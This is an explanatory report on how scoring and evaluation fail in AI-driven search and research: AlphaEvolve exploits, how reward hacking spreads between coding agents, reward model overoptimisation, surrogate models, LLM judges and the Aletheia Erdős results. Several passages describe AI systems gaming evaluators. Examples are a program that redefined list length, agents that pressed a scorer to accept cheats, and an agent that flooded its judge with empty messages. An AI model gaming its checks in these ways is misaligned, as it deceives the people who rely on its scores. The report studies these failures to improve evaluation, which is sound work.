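Georgiev and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how unequal the four distances are, divided by the square of the polygon's shortest side. They also rescaled every polygon to the same overall size. The hexagon's shortest side is 10⁻¹², so the division multiplies its error by 10²⁴ and heavily penalises crowding the points together. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians had found before, but it found none in which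 every vertex is equidistant from four.

Their paper mentions the same difficulty when an evaluator checks only selected points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. For example, the function −sin²(10πx) is zero at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and negative everywhere in between, so an evaluator that checks only those eleven values would pass it. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models used in an evaluator.

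### A list with a new idea of length

The evaluators in these problems measured numbers and shapes. When the candidate is a program, it may also supply some of the objects that the evaluator measures. One of the mathematicians Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed reported that AlphaEvolve had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The evaluation function was unchanged and still measured the length of a list, but the candidate's code now defined that length.

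Another participant said that when they thought an experiment was doing well, it was often cheating. Bäuerle and colleagues call such cases a frequent failure, even though a second AI system had checked each setup for known loopholes. They don't give a rate for the more than 2,300 experiments in the study. Similar flaws have also produced some false reports of software speed-ups.

### How one inflated score spreads

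An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single round of selection, because high scorers become parents. Suppose a population has 1,000 programs, one of which has an exploit that puts it above all the others. Each parent of the next round is the better of two programs drawn at random, and children inherit the exploit. If a share x of the population has it, the share in the next round is on average

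1 − (1 − x)² = 2x − x².

While the exploit is rare, its share roughly doubles each round. It reaches about 64% after ten rounds and 98% after twelve, unless chance removes it at the start. If only a fraction q of the children keep the exploit, its share changes by a factor of 2q each round instead, so it dies out when q is below one half.

The variety in AlphaEvolve's database slows this down. But in search mode, if the best object so far is invalid, even programs that contain no exploit start from it and have to beat its score. In the triangle problem, adding the graph at 7/12 brings the result closer to the true curve, but under the first score the larger set gets 0.0192, so it could not have replaced an entry at 0.0185.

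An exploit can benefit even programs that did not inherit it. In one GenProg experiment, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One program had disabled the comparison with the correct answers, so the evaluator gave full marks to it and every other program.

Nobody seems to have measured how exploits spread through a population like AlphaEvolve's, but researchers have measured how they spread among AI agents that read one another's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on programming tasks, using a test system they knew was flawed, until the models often passed without solving the task. They then gave untrained agents some of these models' passing programs as examples, always from different tasks. They counted a program as a hack only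 if it contained one of three known ways round the tests, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter set.

The table gives the share of hacks among the programs that the receiving agents wrote, for two of the trained models:

| Receiving model | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 3 examples | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 10 examples | Gemma-3-12B, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
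| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Rates differ greatly between models, and an agent with a low rate may be declining to copy the hack or may be unable to. Low rates were also not always stable across setups. When the ten examples came from the Qwen model and agents could revise their programs after seeing why the tests had failed, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in about 25% of the tasks it had failed at first. The true rates could be higher, since the definition covers only three known hacks.

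Hu and colleagues also ran chains of agents in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing programs. On the full set of tasks, correct programs generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that the receiving model could solve at most half the time on its own, hacks persisted in several chains after the original source was gone. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that started from the Gemma model's hacks, the hacks became more common, and the comments justifying them became more numerous and more persuasive.

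A short formula accounts for the difference between easy and hard tasks. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs, k the number of examples an agent sees, θ the chance that it writes a hack when exactly one example is a hack, and u the chance that it passes when none is. If x is small, an agent sees one hacked example with probability of about kx, so it writes a hack with probability kxθ. It passes with probability of about u. The share of hacks at the next step is therefore about

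x′ = (kθ/u) · x.

Hacks spread if kθ/u is above 1 and fade if it is below 1, where u is the rate at which agents pass without hacks. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an initial share of 1% falls to about 0.2% after three steps if u is 90%, but rises to nearly 5% if u is 30%. Hacks spread on hard tasks because they compete with few honest successes.

These are not estimates for an evolutionary search. The agents saw a sample of everything that had passed, whereas AlphaEvolve favours the highest-scoring programs, which should help an exploit that outscores legitimate ones. The reasoning about hard tasks probably still applies, because a search that has stalled near a record finds few genuine improvements, so an exploit that appears then has little competition.

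Agents sometimes target the evaluator directly. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Exploit or discovery

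Some strange candidates score highly without exploiting an error in the evaluator. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they used MAP-Elites to collect fast gaits for every combination of how long each foot touches the ground. They assumed that no gait could work without the feet touching the ground, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Since the purpose was to prepare for broken legs, a gait that needs no feet is a useful result.

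In another experiment, researchers had a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible, then disabled its gripper to see what it could do without grasping. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open, letting the arm hold the box firmly. Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow gait as a legitimate solution but say that the forced grip undermined the experimenters' intent. Yet both solutions overcame a handicap in a way nobody had considered. The forced grip spoils an experiment on pushing, but for an engineer who wants a damaged arm to keep working, it is as much of a discovery as the elbow gait.

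So the same behaviour can be an exploit for one purpose and a discovery for another. Exploits and discoveries both get high scores, so people can't use the score to tell them apart. They have to judge by the intended goal, and some ways of doing this are much more reliable than others.

The firmest check is a proof or a complete test. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a switching problem and got solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The team suspected an error in the scoring and tested every possible input, and the rules passed. The search had used the order in which the software evaluated the rules, so it needed fewer of them.

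When no complete test exists, it can help to test a solution under different conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two signals of different frequencies, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit depended on the laboratory's temperature and on peculiarities of that chip. Lehman and colleagues list it among the legitimate surprises. That is fair for an experiment on what evolution can do, but a manufacturer who needed a million working copies would have to reject the circuit.

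Mathematical results can have the same limitation even when every number is correct. Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of N whole numbers with few different sums and few different products, in arithmetic modulo a prime p of about N². Known constructions get both counts down to about N^(3/2). For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The team analysed them and concluded that the advantage came from N being fairly small and would become negligible as N grew, so the sets are not evidence for a better general bound.

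Often an expert has to judge the results. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues evolved models of underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, using a standard geological criterion as the fitness function. They were delighted with the results. A specialist then applied knowledge that the criterion left out, and said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept the models, because they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks.

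Experts can be unsure, however. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues couldn't tell whether a result was a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy. Some participants let the search continue to see whether simpler versions would emerge.

A solution's strange appearance is weak evidence that the search has exploited an error in the evaluator. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and expected the smooth steering that textbooks describe. Many of the robots spun towards the light instead. The spinning looked inefficient, but these robots still worked at high speeds where the textbook design failed, coped better with differences between individual machines and got stuck in corners less often.

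Even a clear exploit can be useful to people who study evaluators. The aircraft brakes would have been disastrous on a real carrier, but Feldt's experience with them led him to propose using evolution to look for faults in software. His papers became early works in what is now called search-based software engineering.

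## Predictive models used in place of slow or costly measurements

A computer can check one of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods in less than a thousandth of a second, but many other evaluations are far slower. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a battery cell that must be charged and discharged for about four days, a network simulation that runs for 11 to 27 hours and an optical design that takes about 10 hours to simulate. At four days per candidate, a single test rig would take about 11 years to score 1,000 candidates.

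When a measurement is slow, the usual substitute is a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the measurement's result. Examples include docking scores for drug candidates and wiring estimates for computer chips. The need for surrogates is probably growing, because LLMs have made candidates easy to produce. *Scaling Science* (2026) argues that, for this reason, evaluation is becoming the bottleneck of scientific discovery.

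### The cycle of predicting and measuring

A search with a surrogate usually repeats five steps:

1. Measure a few candidates, ideally quite different ones.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Search as before, but score candidates with the surrogate, which may allow millions of them.
4. Measure the few candidates with the best predictions.
5. Add these results to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to step 3.

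Step 4 reveals candidates that the surrogate overrated, and the refit then lowers the predictions for similar ones. But if the surrogate underrates a good candidate, the search never selects it, so nobody measures it and the mistake stays in the model. *Scaling Science* warns that the biases of earlier evaluators may grow over time in this way, and recommends recording which version of an evaluator was used for each decision.

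### Why the search moves away from its data

A surrogate is most accurate for candidates like those already measured. Suppose 100 candidates resemble the measured ones and 10,000 do not. Every candidate has a true value of 0, but the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first group and 1 for the second. The highest prediction will be about 0.25 in the first group and about 3.85 in the second. The search will almost certainly pick an unfamiliar candidate, even though the surrogate does not overrate such candidates on average.

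Unfamiliar candidates also tend to be far more numerous than familiar ones. A protein 200 amino acids long has 3,800 variants that differ from it in one position, about 7.2 million that differ in two and about 9 billion that differ in three. A laboratory might measure most of the first group, but an optimiser that can change three positions will spend nearly all its time in the last. The result is distribution shift, a mismatch between the surrogate's training data and the candidates it has to score.

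Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on green fluorescent protein, for which other researchers had published measurements of many variants. They trained a surrogate on sequences close to the natural one, then used it to search a wider range without refitting it. The predicted score of the selected variants rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

### How a learned reward goes wrong

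The foundational measurement of this effect comes from language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, which stands in for human opinion by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing how far such a model can be trusted requires many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided that expense by using a second, larger model in place of human raters.

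This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold model could then score every result at little expense.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the proxy's score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

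To compare stages of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With the gold score of the original model set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already seen. The team doubts that the second formula holds very close to d = 0.

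The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other at d = e^(α/β − 1). One can then work out how much of the peak gain is left at other distances:

| Distance d, compared with the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |
| Three times | −300% | −30% |

The columns do not show that best-of-n is more dangerous than reinforcement learning. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so if the gain peaked at about 147 samples, it would not disappear until about 24 million. Reinforcement learning diverges much faster, and it reached a somewhat higher peak in the experiments.

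Noise like that in the 1,000-candidate example would not explain the decline, because more selection always helped in that example. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

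A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is reassuring about more capable optimisers, but the team tested only two sizes, so it is weak support for a general rule. They also expected that models able to manipulate a proxy deliberately might break the pattern.

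The gold model was itself trained on human ratings, so the experiment also does not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. The two models share an architecture, which may make their errors more alike than those of a model and a person.

### What later work adds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences between answers as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the decline seems better established than its exact form.

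Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. This is evidence against the idea that a surrogate can be fixed just by finding the feature it overvalues and subtracting it.

The effect of the amount of data is still unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce an explicit law for its effect. That law would be the most useful one for anyone who pays for each measurement.

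The original experiments also did not test step 5 of the cycle, refitting, and Gao and colleagues only calculated its effect. Suppose that a fresh reward model replaces the old one at the start of each of k equal stages, that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The final gold score then increases by βd ln k. Under these assumptions the peak also moves k times further out and becomes k times higher, so four stages could gain four times as much as one. The gain cannot keep growing indefinitely, and the team says the formula must fail once the stages become too short. Refitting also does not reduce the losses due to noise.

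### Evolving the surrogate with the programs

Two thousand measurements would be impractical if each took four days. Liu and colleagues try to use far fewer by having an LLM write surrogates, which are small Python programs that predict how well a candidate program will score. Their system, Janus, evolves a population of surrogates alongside a population of the programs that the user wants, under one budget of real measurements.

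This approach relies on the physics and engineering an LLM has learned before it is given any data from the problem. In one test, surrogates predicted how many computers could send data at once before a network became congested. Each was fitted to 12 simulations and then tested on eight new network settings. The LLM's formula was off by an average of half a step on the scale of tested sender numbers, compared with 2.1 steps for the best conventional surrogate. The LLM could use prior knowledge that networks have limited capacity to write a sudden change into its formula, while the other surrogates had to infer the change from a few data points.

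Janus selects surrogates by how well they find the best candidates. It fits each surrogate's adjustable numbers to the measured results and gives it the score

λ_R(1 − R_k) + λ_N N_k + λ_ρ ρ.

R_k is the regret, which is small if the surrogate's top k candidates include one close to the best. N_k measures how closely the surrogate's top k match the true top k, and ρ measures how well it ranks all the measured candidates. The λs are weights, with most of the weight on the first two terms.

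A surrogate's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it identifies the best candidate. For example, if five candidates have true values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, one surrogate might predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3.5, and another 4, 3, 2, 1 and 10. The first has a smaller average error (1.3 against 1.6) and a higher rank correlation (0.9 against 0). But a user who can measure only one candidate would pick the one worth 4 using the first surrogate and the one worth 10 using the second.

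Different surrogates may be reliable for different kinds of program, so Janus groups similar programs and keeps a separate rating of each surrogate for each group. It updates the ratings of the surrogates that supported a recommended program according to how well that program turns out. The highest-rated surrogates for a group then jointly score new programs of that kind.

The next program to measure is the one with the highest value of

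w_q · p · s + w_u · p · σ + w_n · η,

where s is the predicted score, p the predicted chance that the program is valid, σ the uncertainty and η the program's distance from known groups. The ws are weights. Uncertainty counts in a program's favour here, because a measurement will follow. Only a program that has passed a real measurement can become a parent, so an overrated one wastes a measurement but has no descendants.

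The comparison system evolved programs in the same way, without surrogates. The table shows how many measurements each system needed to reach 99% of the comparison system's final improvement:

| Task | What the program decides | Without surrogates | Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | Current at each stage of a fast charge | 82 | 32 |
| Network queues | When to signal congestion | 222 | 100 |
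| Optical splitter | Layout that sends two wavelengths to different outputs | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor | Feed rates and cooling temperatures | 15 | 3 |
| Perishable stock | Daily deliveries to eight shops | 29 | 5 |

The average saving is 59%, and Janus also finished ahead on all five tasks. The savings in the last two rows are less certain, because three or five results are hardly enough to fit a surrogate and each figure comes from three runs. The LLM's prior knowledge or luck may account for much of the advantage there. Without those two tasks, the average saving is 44%.

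A poor surrogate can make a search perform worse. Liu and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a standard surrogate that predicts a candidate's score from the scores of similar candidates. They judged similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the programs' code. On four of the five tasks, the search did worse with this surrogate than without one, probably because programs with similar code can behave very differently.

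On the optical splitter, full Janus improved the starting design by 656%, compared with 430% when the surrogates did not evolve and 405% when Janus selected them by overall rank correlation alone. These results vary widely between runs. On network queues, selecting surrogates by rank correlation made little difference (5.8% instead of 6.0%), so the selection rule seems to matter much more for some problems than for others. With a weaker LLM on the battery task, Janus was behind for much of the search but still finished ahead.

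All five tasks used simulations instead of physical experiments, even for the "real" measurements. The battery score came from a simulation of 30 charging cycles, followed by another model's forecast of the battery's lifetime. The results show that Janus can reduce the number of calls to a slow simulator, but not that its winning charging programs would preserve an actual battery.

*QDA* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using a fixed formula suggested by theory as its surrogate. Its LLM agents look for ways to compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely. The formula measures how far the compressed model's word predictions differ from the original's, and it is 350 to 990 times faster than a full evaluation.

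A fixed formula needs no training data, but an agent that could read the evaluator might improve the score without improving the model. *QDA* therefore prevents the agents from accessing the evaluator, its reference data and the final tests. Janus can use new measurements to detect when a surrogate has become unreliable and replace it, whereas a fixed formula depends on people having chosen it well at the start.

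### What the safeguards cost

Suppose a surrogate has scored four unmeasured candidates, and also estimates the typical size of its own error for each:

| Candidate | Prediction | Typical error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 7.5 | 5 | 12 |

The best choice of rule depends on how many candidates the user can measure:

| Rule | Order of measurement | Best value after one | Best value after two |
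|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction | C, B | 3 | 7 |
| Prediction minus error | B, A | 7 | 7 |
| Highest prediction with an error below 3 | B, A | 7 | 7 |
| Prediction plus error | C, D | 3 | 12 |

Subtracting the error penalises uncertainty. This penalty avoids the overrated candidate C but also misses D, the best of the four, because the surrogate's predictions for both are equally uncertain. A penalty suits a user who must act on the prediction without checking it. Someone who can tolerate a failed measurement may do better to add the error, as Janus does. This is risky, because if D had also been worth 3, both measurements would have been wasted.

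The penalty also has to be the right size. If the rule subtracted only half the error, C would come first again with 7.5. The error is itself an estimate, which Janus bases on past mistakes and on disagreement between surrogates. If all the surrogates rest on the same false assumption about a new kind of program, the estimate can be far too small.

The third rule excludes any candidate whose prediction is too uncertain, however good the predicted value. A limit on distance from the measured data has much the same effect, and it does not require the surrogate to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. But such a limit also rules out some discoveries. For example, a search that may change only two positions in a protein cannot find an improvement that needs three changes at once.

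Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, the softer limit used for language models, did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early, though they warn that other training settings might give a different result. By their formulas, stopping too early loses fairly little, since the model has already made at least three quarters of the peak gain at half the distance to the peak. But researchers cannot tell from the proxy score where the peak is.

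Both safeguards leave underrated candidates unmeasured. Janus deals with this by sometimes measuring a new program without using the surrogates' predictions. Liu and colleagues did not test the system with this feature removed, so its value is unknown. Suppose the surrogates wrongly reject a promising family that makes up 5% of new programs. Twenty random measurements would have a 64% chance of including at least one member of the family. Raising the chance to 95% would take 59 measurements, and the whole budget was 70 in the tests of Janus's components on the optical splitter.

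## Judging work that has no agreed score

A surrogate can be wrong, but people can check it by making the measurement it stands in for. No such measurement exists for originality, explanatory value or importance, so a search meant to select for them needs a person or language model to act as a judge and rate candidates without a formula. People are too slow to rate thousands of candidates, so researchers have tried language models instead.

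### A search with only a judge to guide it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built an evolutionary search, MADE, in which every score comes from a language model. It works like this:

1. A model splits the user's request into separate requirements. A request for a chart becomes a list of questions, such as whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title.
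2. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, writes four candidates.
3. The system turns each candidate into something the judge can inspect, for instance by running the code that draws the chart. It discards candidates that fail to run.
4. A larger model, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met or unmet and explains what is missing. The score is the share of requirements met.
5. The better half become parents, and the small model revises them with the help of the judge's comments. The best candidate also passes unchanged into the next round.

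The team ran three rounds on four sets of tasks: building AI software (DevAI), using abilities such as planning and reasoning (BigGen), following instructions with many conditions (InfoBench), and writing code to reproduce a reference chart (MatPlotBench).

| Measure | Without evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| DevAI, requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI, tasks fully solved | 3.6% | 1.8% |
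| BigGen, average score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| InfoBench hard set, all conditions met | 72% | 95% |
| MatPlotBench, score from 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that MADE scored 61.9% on DevAI, far above the 39.9% of the best rival system. But MADE's first drafts had already reached 48.5%, so about two fifths of that lead existed before any evolution. Evolution also did not increase the number of finished programs. The percentages fit two solved tasks out of 55 before evolution and one after. Losing one task may be chance, but it is odd, because a search that always keeps its best candidate should not lose a finished program. Perhaps the judge's marks changed between rounds, or the final assessment used different ones.

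On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge that guided the search also gave the final scores. The paper names no separate assessor for the other two, and it reports no human check on any of the four. The rise from 4.28 to 4.90 could have happened because the answers got better or because the search settled on answers whose faults this judge overlooks.

Suppose a first draft fails four requirements, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of consistently overlooking each failure. The search repairs only the failures the judge reports, so the final candidate passes on every point but has only a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of meeting all four requirements. Having people or a different model assess the winning candidates would show how large this effect is.

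The team tested whether the judge gives consistent ratings. On charts, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.93 when they added noise to the images and about 0.90 when they made the model's answers more random, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good consistency, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a judge could miss the same mistake every time.

### One program, every possible score

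Brown, He and colleagues (2025) had a much worse experience with model scores in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, published the same month. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to look for bijections, which pair each member of one set with exactly one member of another. For example, there are 14 ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 4 so that no three of them appear in decreasing order, and also 14 staircase-shaped paths called Dyck paths on a 4 × 4 grid. Anyone can list both sets and pair them off, but mathematicians want a rule that works for every size and shows why the two sets match.

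Brown and colleagues averaged three automatic counts of how close a program came to a perfect pairing. Insight can't be counted this way, so they also had a language model check whether the program was cheating (by listing both sets, for instance), whether the code did what its description claimed, and whether the rule was simple and revealed some structure. The final score was a weighted average of the counts and the model's scores.

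OpenEvolve rediscovered a known bijection on one problem after 60 iterations. On the problem just described it never got beyond 13 of the 14 arrangements, although GPT-5 had given a correct answer when asked directly. On the third problem, which is open, it produced a program with a near-perfect score, but a mathematician would immediately reject the program because it searched for each partner instead of following a rule.

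When the team had the same model score the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the entire possible range. The team does not say how often this happened, but it made choosing a weight for the model's score very difficult. For example, if all its outputs are valid, a program that reaches 13 of the 14 arrangements gets 0.95 from the counts, and one that reaches 8 gets 0.71. If the model's score can land anywhere from 0 to 1, chance can reverse their order at any weight above 19%. But suppose a cheating program gets a perfect 1 from the counts, and the model reliably gives it 0 and gives a score of 1 to the honest program that reaches 8. The honest program then comes out ahead only if the model's weight is above 22%, so no single weight solves both problems.

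Brown and colleagues concluded that models are better used as filters than as scorers. A filter rejects cheating programs regardless of their counts, and the rest are ranked by count. The filter has to be reliable, because a cheating program that gets past it will probably win. If it misses 5% of cheating programs and a run produces 60 of them, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The team therefore wants an expert to inspect the leading programs from time to time.

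The two studies conflict less than they may seem to, because MADE's judge answered narrow questions about a chart, while Brown and colleagues asked for a numerical score for how much insight a program gave. Splitting a request into parts helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has a list of yes-or-no questions that together measure mathematical insight. Brown and colleagues also tried to evolve "combinatorial interpretations", which explain a formula by finding a family of objects that it counts. The computer could check the counts, but the team got no reliable ratings of quality. Even people found the programs hard to assess, because many came with long, promising definitions that turned out to be nonsense when anyone tried to construct an example.

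A judge can also be biased towards what is familiar. One of the bijection problems used a slightly unusual definition from a recent paper, and the model's early feedback focused on replacing it with the standard one. The team fixed this with careful prompting, but the case is worrying for anyone who wants a model to recognise original work.

### An agent that trained against its judge

Inconsistent scores are partly a matter of luck. During training, a model can also find a judge's fixed weaknesses, as Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta discovered in *Gaia2* (2026). Gaia2 gives an AI agent tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as handling emails and calendars. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with reference actions. It requires an exact match where one is possible, for example on which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge free text.

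The team used an early version of this verifier as the reward for training an agent. The agent learned to overwhelm the judge with messages that it accepted even though they contained no meaningful information. This happened in search tasks, where only the final answer counts, so the verifier could make few exact checks. Adding a general check on the style of answers stopped the problem. The paper does not report how often the trained agent wrote such messages.

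Froger and colleagues also compared verifiers on 450 runs that people had labelled by hand. A language model that judged whole runs on its own agreed with the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. These figures imply that it passed about a third of the failed runs. A verifier that combined exact checks with narrow questions to the same model agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were successes.

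That is strong evidence for giving a judge as little to decide as possible. It is weaker evidence that the verifier would stay reliable if agents were trained against it, because the 450 runs came from various models doing the tasks in the ordinary way, and training can make an agent behave very differently.

### Correct answers that nobody wanted

Mathematics has a better standard of correctness than most fields, so it is easier to see there what correctness doesn't measure. In December 2025 Google DeepMind tried its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, one part of Aletheia proposes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the result or the attempts run out.

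Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened next. The checker left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200:

| Assessment | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
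| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The often-quoted 6.5% is the sum of the last two rows. It is not the rate at which Aletheia solves open problems, because the checker had already removed most of the 700. Dividing 13 by 700 does not give that rate either. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include both new proofs and old ones found in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

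The 50 answers in the second row were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. The Decoder reports that the researchers see this as a form of specification gaming, in which the system reinterprets a question to make it as easy as possible. Feng and colleagues' paper attributes most cases to more ordinary causes: nobody had told Aletheia the database's conventions, and some technical terms have several legitimate meanings.

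Selection can turn occasional misreadings into a large share of the correct answers, whichever explanation is right. Suppose a system misreads 10 of 100 problems in a way that makes them easy, and solves 70% of those but only 2% of the problems it reads correctly. It solves 7 misread problems and an average of 1.8 of the others, so about 80% of its correct proofs answer the wrong question. In the Aletheia results, the share was 50 out of 63, or 79%. The example's numbers are invented, but they show that this can happen without any tendency to cheat.

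Feng and colleagues spent the most effort finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem, which was harder than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier ones. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one problem, though its authors seemed unaware of this. Another problem closely resembled a question from a 2012 contest used to select China's olympiad team.

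A proof checker such as Lean cannot check whether a statement is new or whether anyone wanted it proved. For example, Aletheia solved Erdős problem 75 as the database stated it. The database had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had made a mistake in writing it down.

The experts thought that none of the four new solutions was enough for a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They rated the solution to problem 1051 highest, and mathematicians later extended it into a paper with the help of AI. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof, but the fifth found one step too loose, and they never agreed on whether the proof was correct.

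Later systems have done much better. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and results on ten open problems that OpenAI released in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. The 68.5% error rate is therefore probably out of date, but it is still necessary to check what a better prover has proved.

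### Scoring originality

One response is to measure originality directly. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks, gives AI agents one score for how much they improve on the best known solution and another for how far their method differs from earlier ones. Somebody has to decide which differences count, as with novelty search.

In one run of the bijection study, 73 programs implemented only 26 different pairings. The team found that some programs computing exactly the same pairing were far apart on a standard numerical measure of text similarity. A novelty score based on that measure would have rewarded rewriting a program without changing what it does. Measuring what the programs do would avoid this, but a new pairing can still be useless.

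### Reviewing whole research projects

The problem is larger when the candidate is an entire research project. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) describes Sakana AI's AI Scientist, first released in 2024, and similar systems as attempts to automate machine-learning research from the idea to the manuscript and its review. An automated reviewer gives such a system a score to work towards, but the reviewer's scores need to be checked against an outside standard to show that they are meaningful. Three papers by a later version of the AI Scientist went through blind human review at a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

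Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, doubt that acceptances of this kind show much. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 poor papers is accepted is 88%.

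Their alternative is to have the people who know the question best grade the work. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

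They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data sets, dropped them too soon and presented weak negative results as important findings. The personas paper's best mark was 3 out of 4 for originality, but this did little to raise its overall score.

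The agents also had AI reviewers, so the experiment also tested automated reviewing. The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts later raised. But it was too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright, and it listed serious and minor faults as if they mattered equally. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which answered the individual comments without improving the research. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

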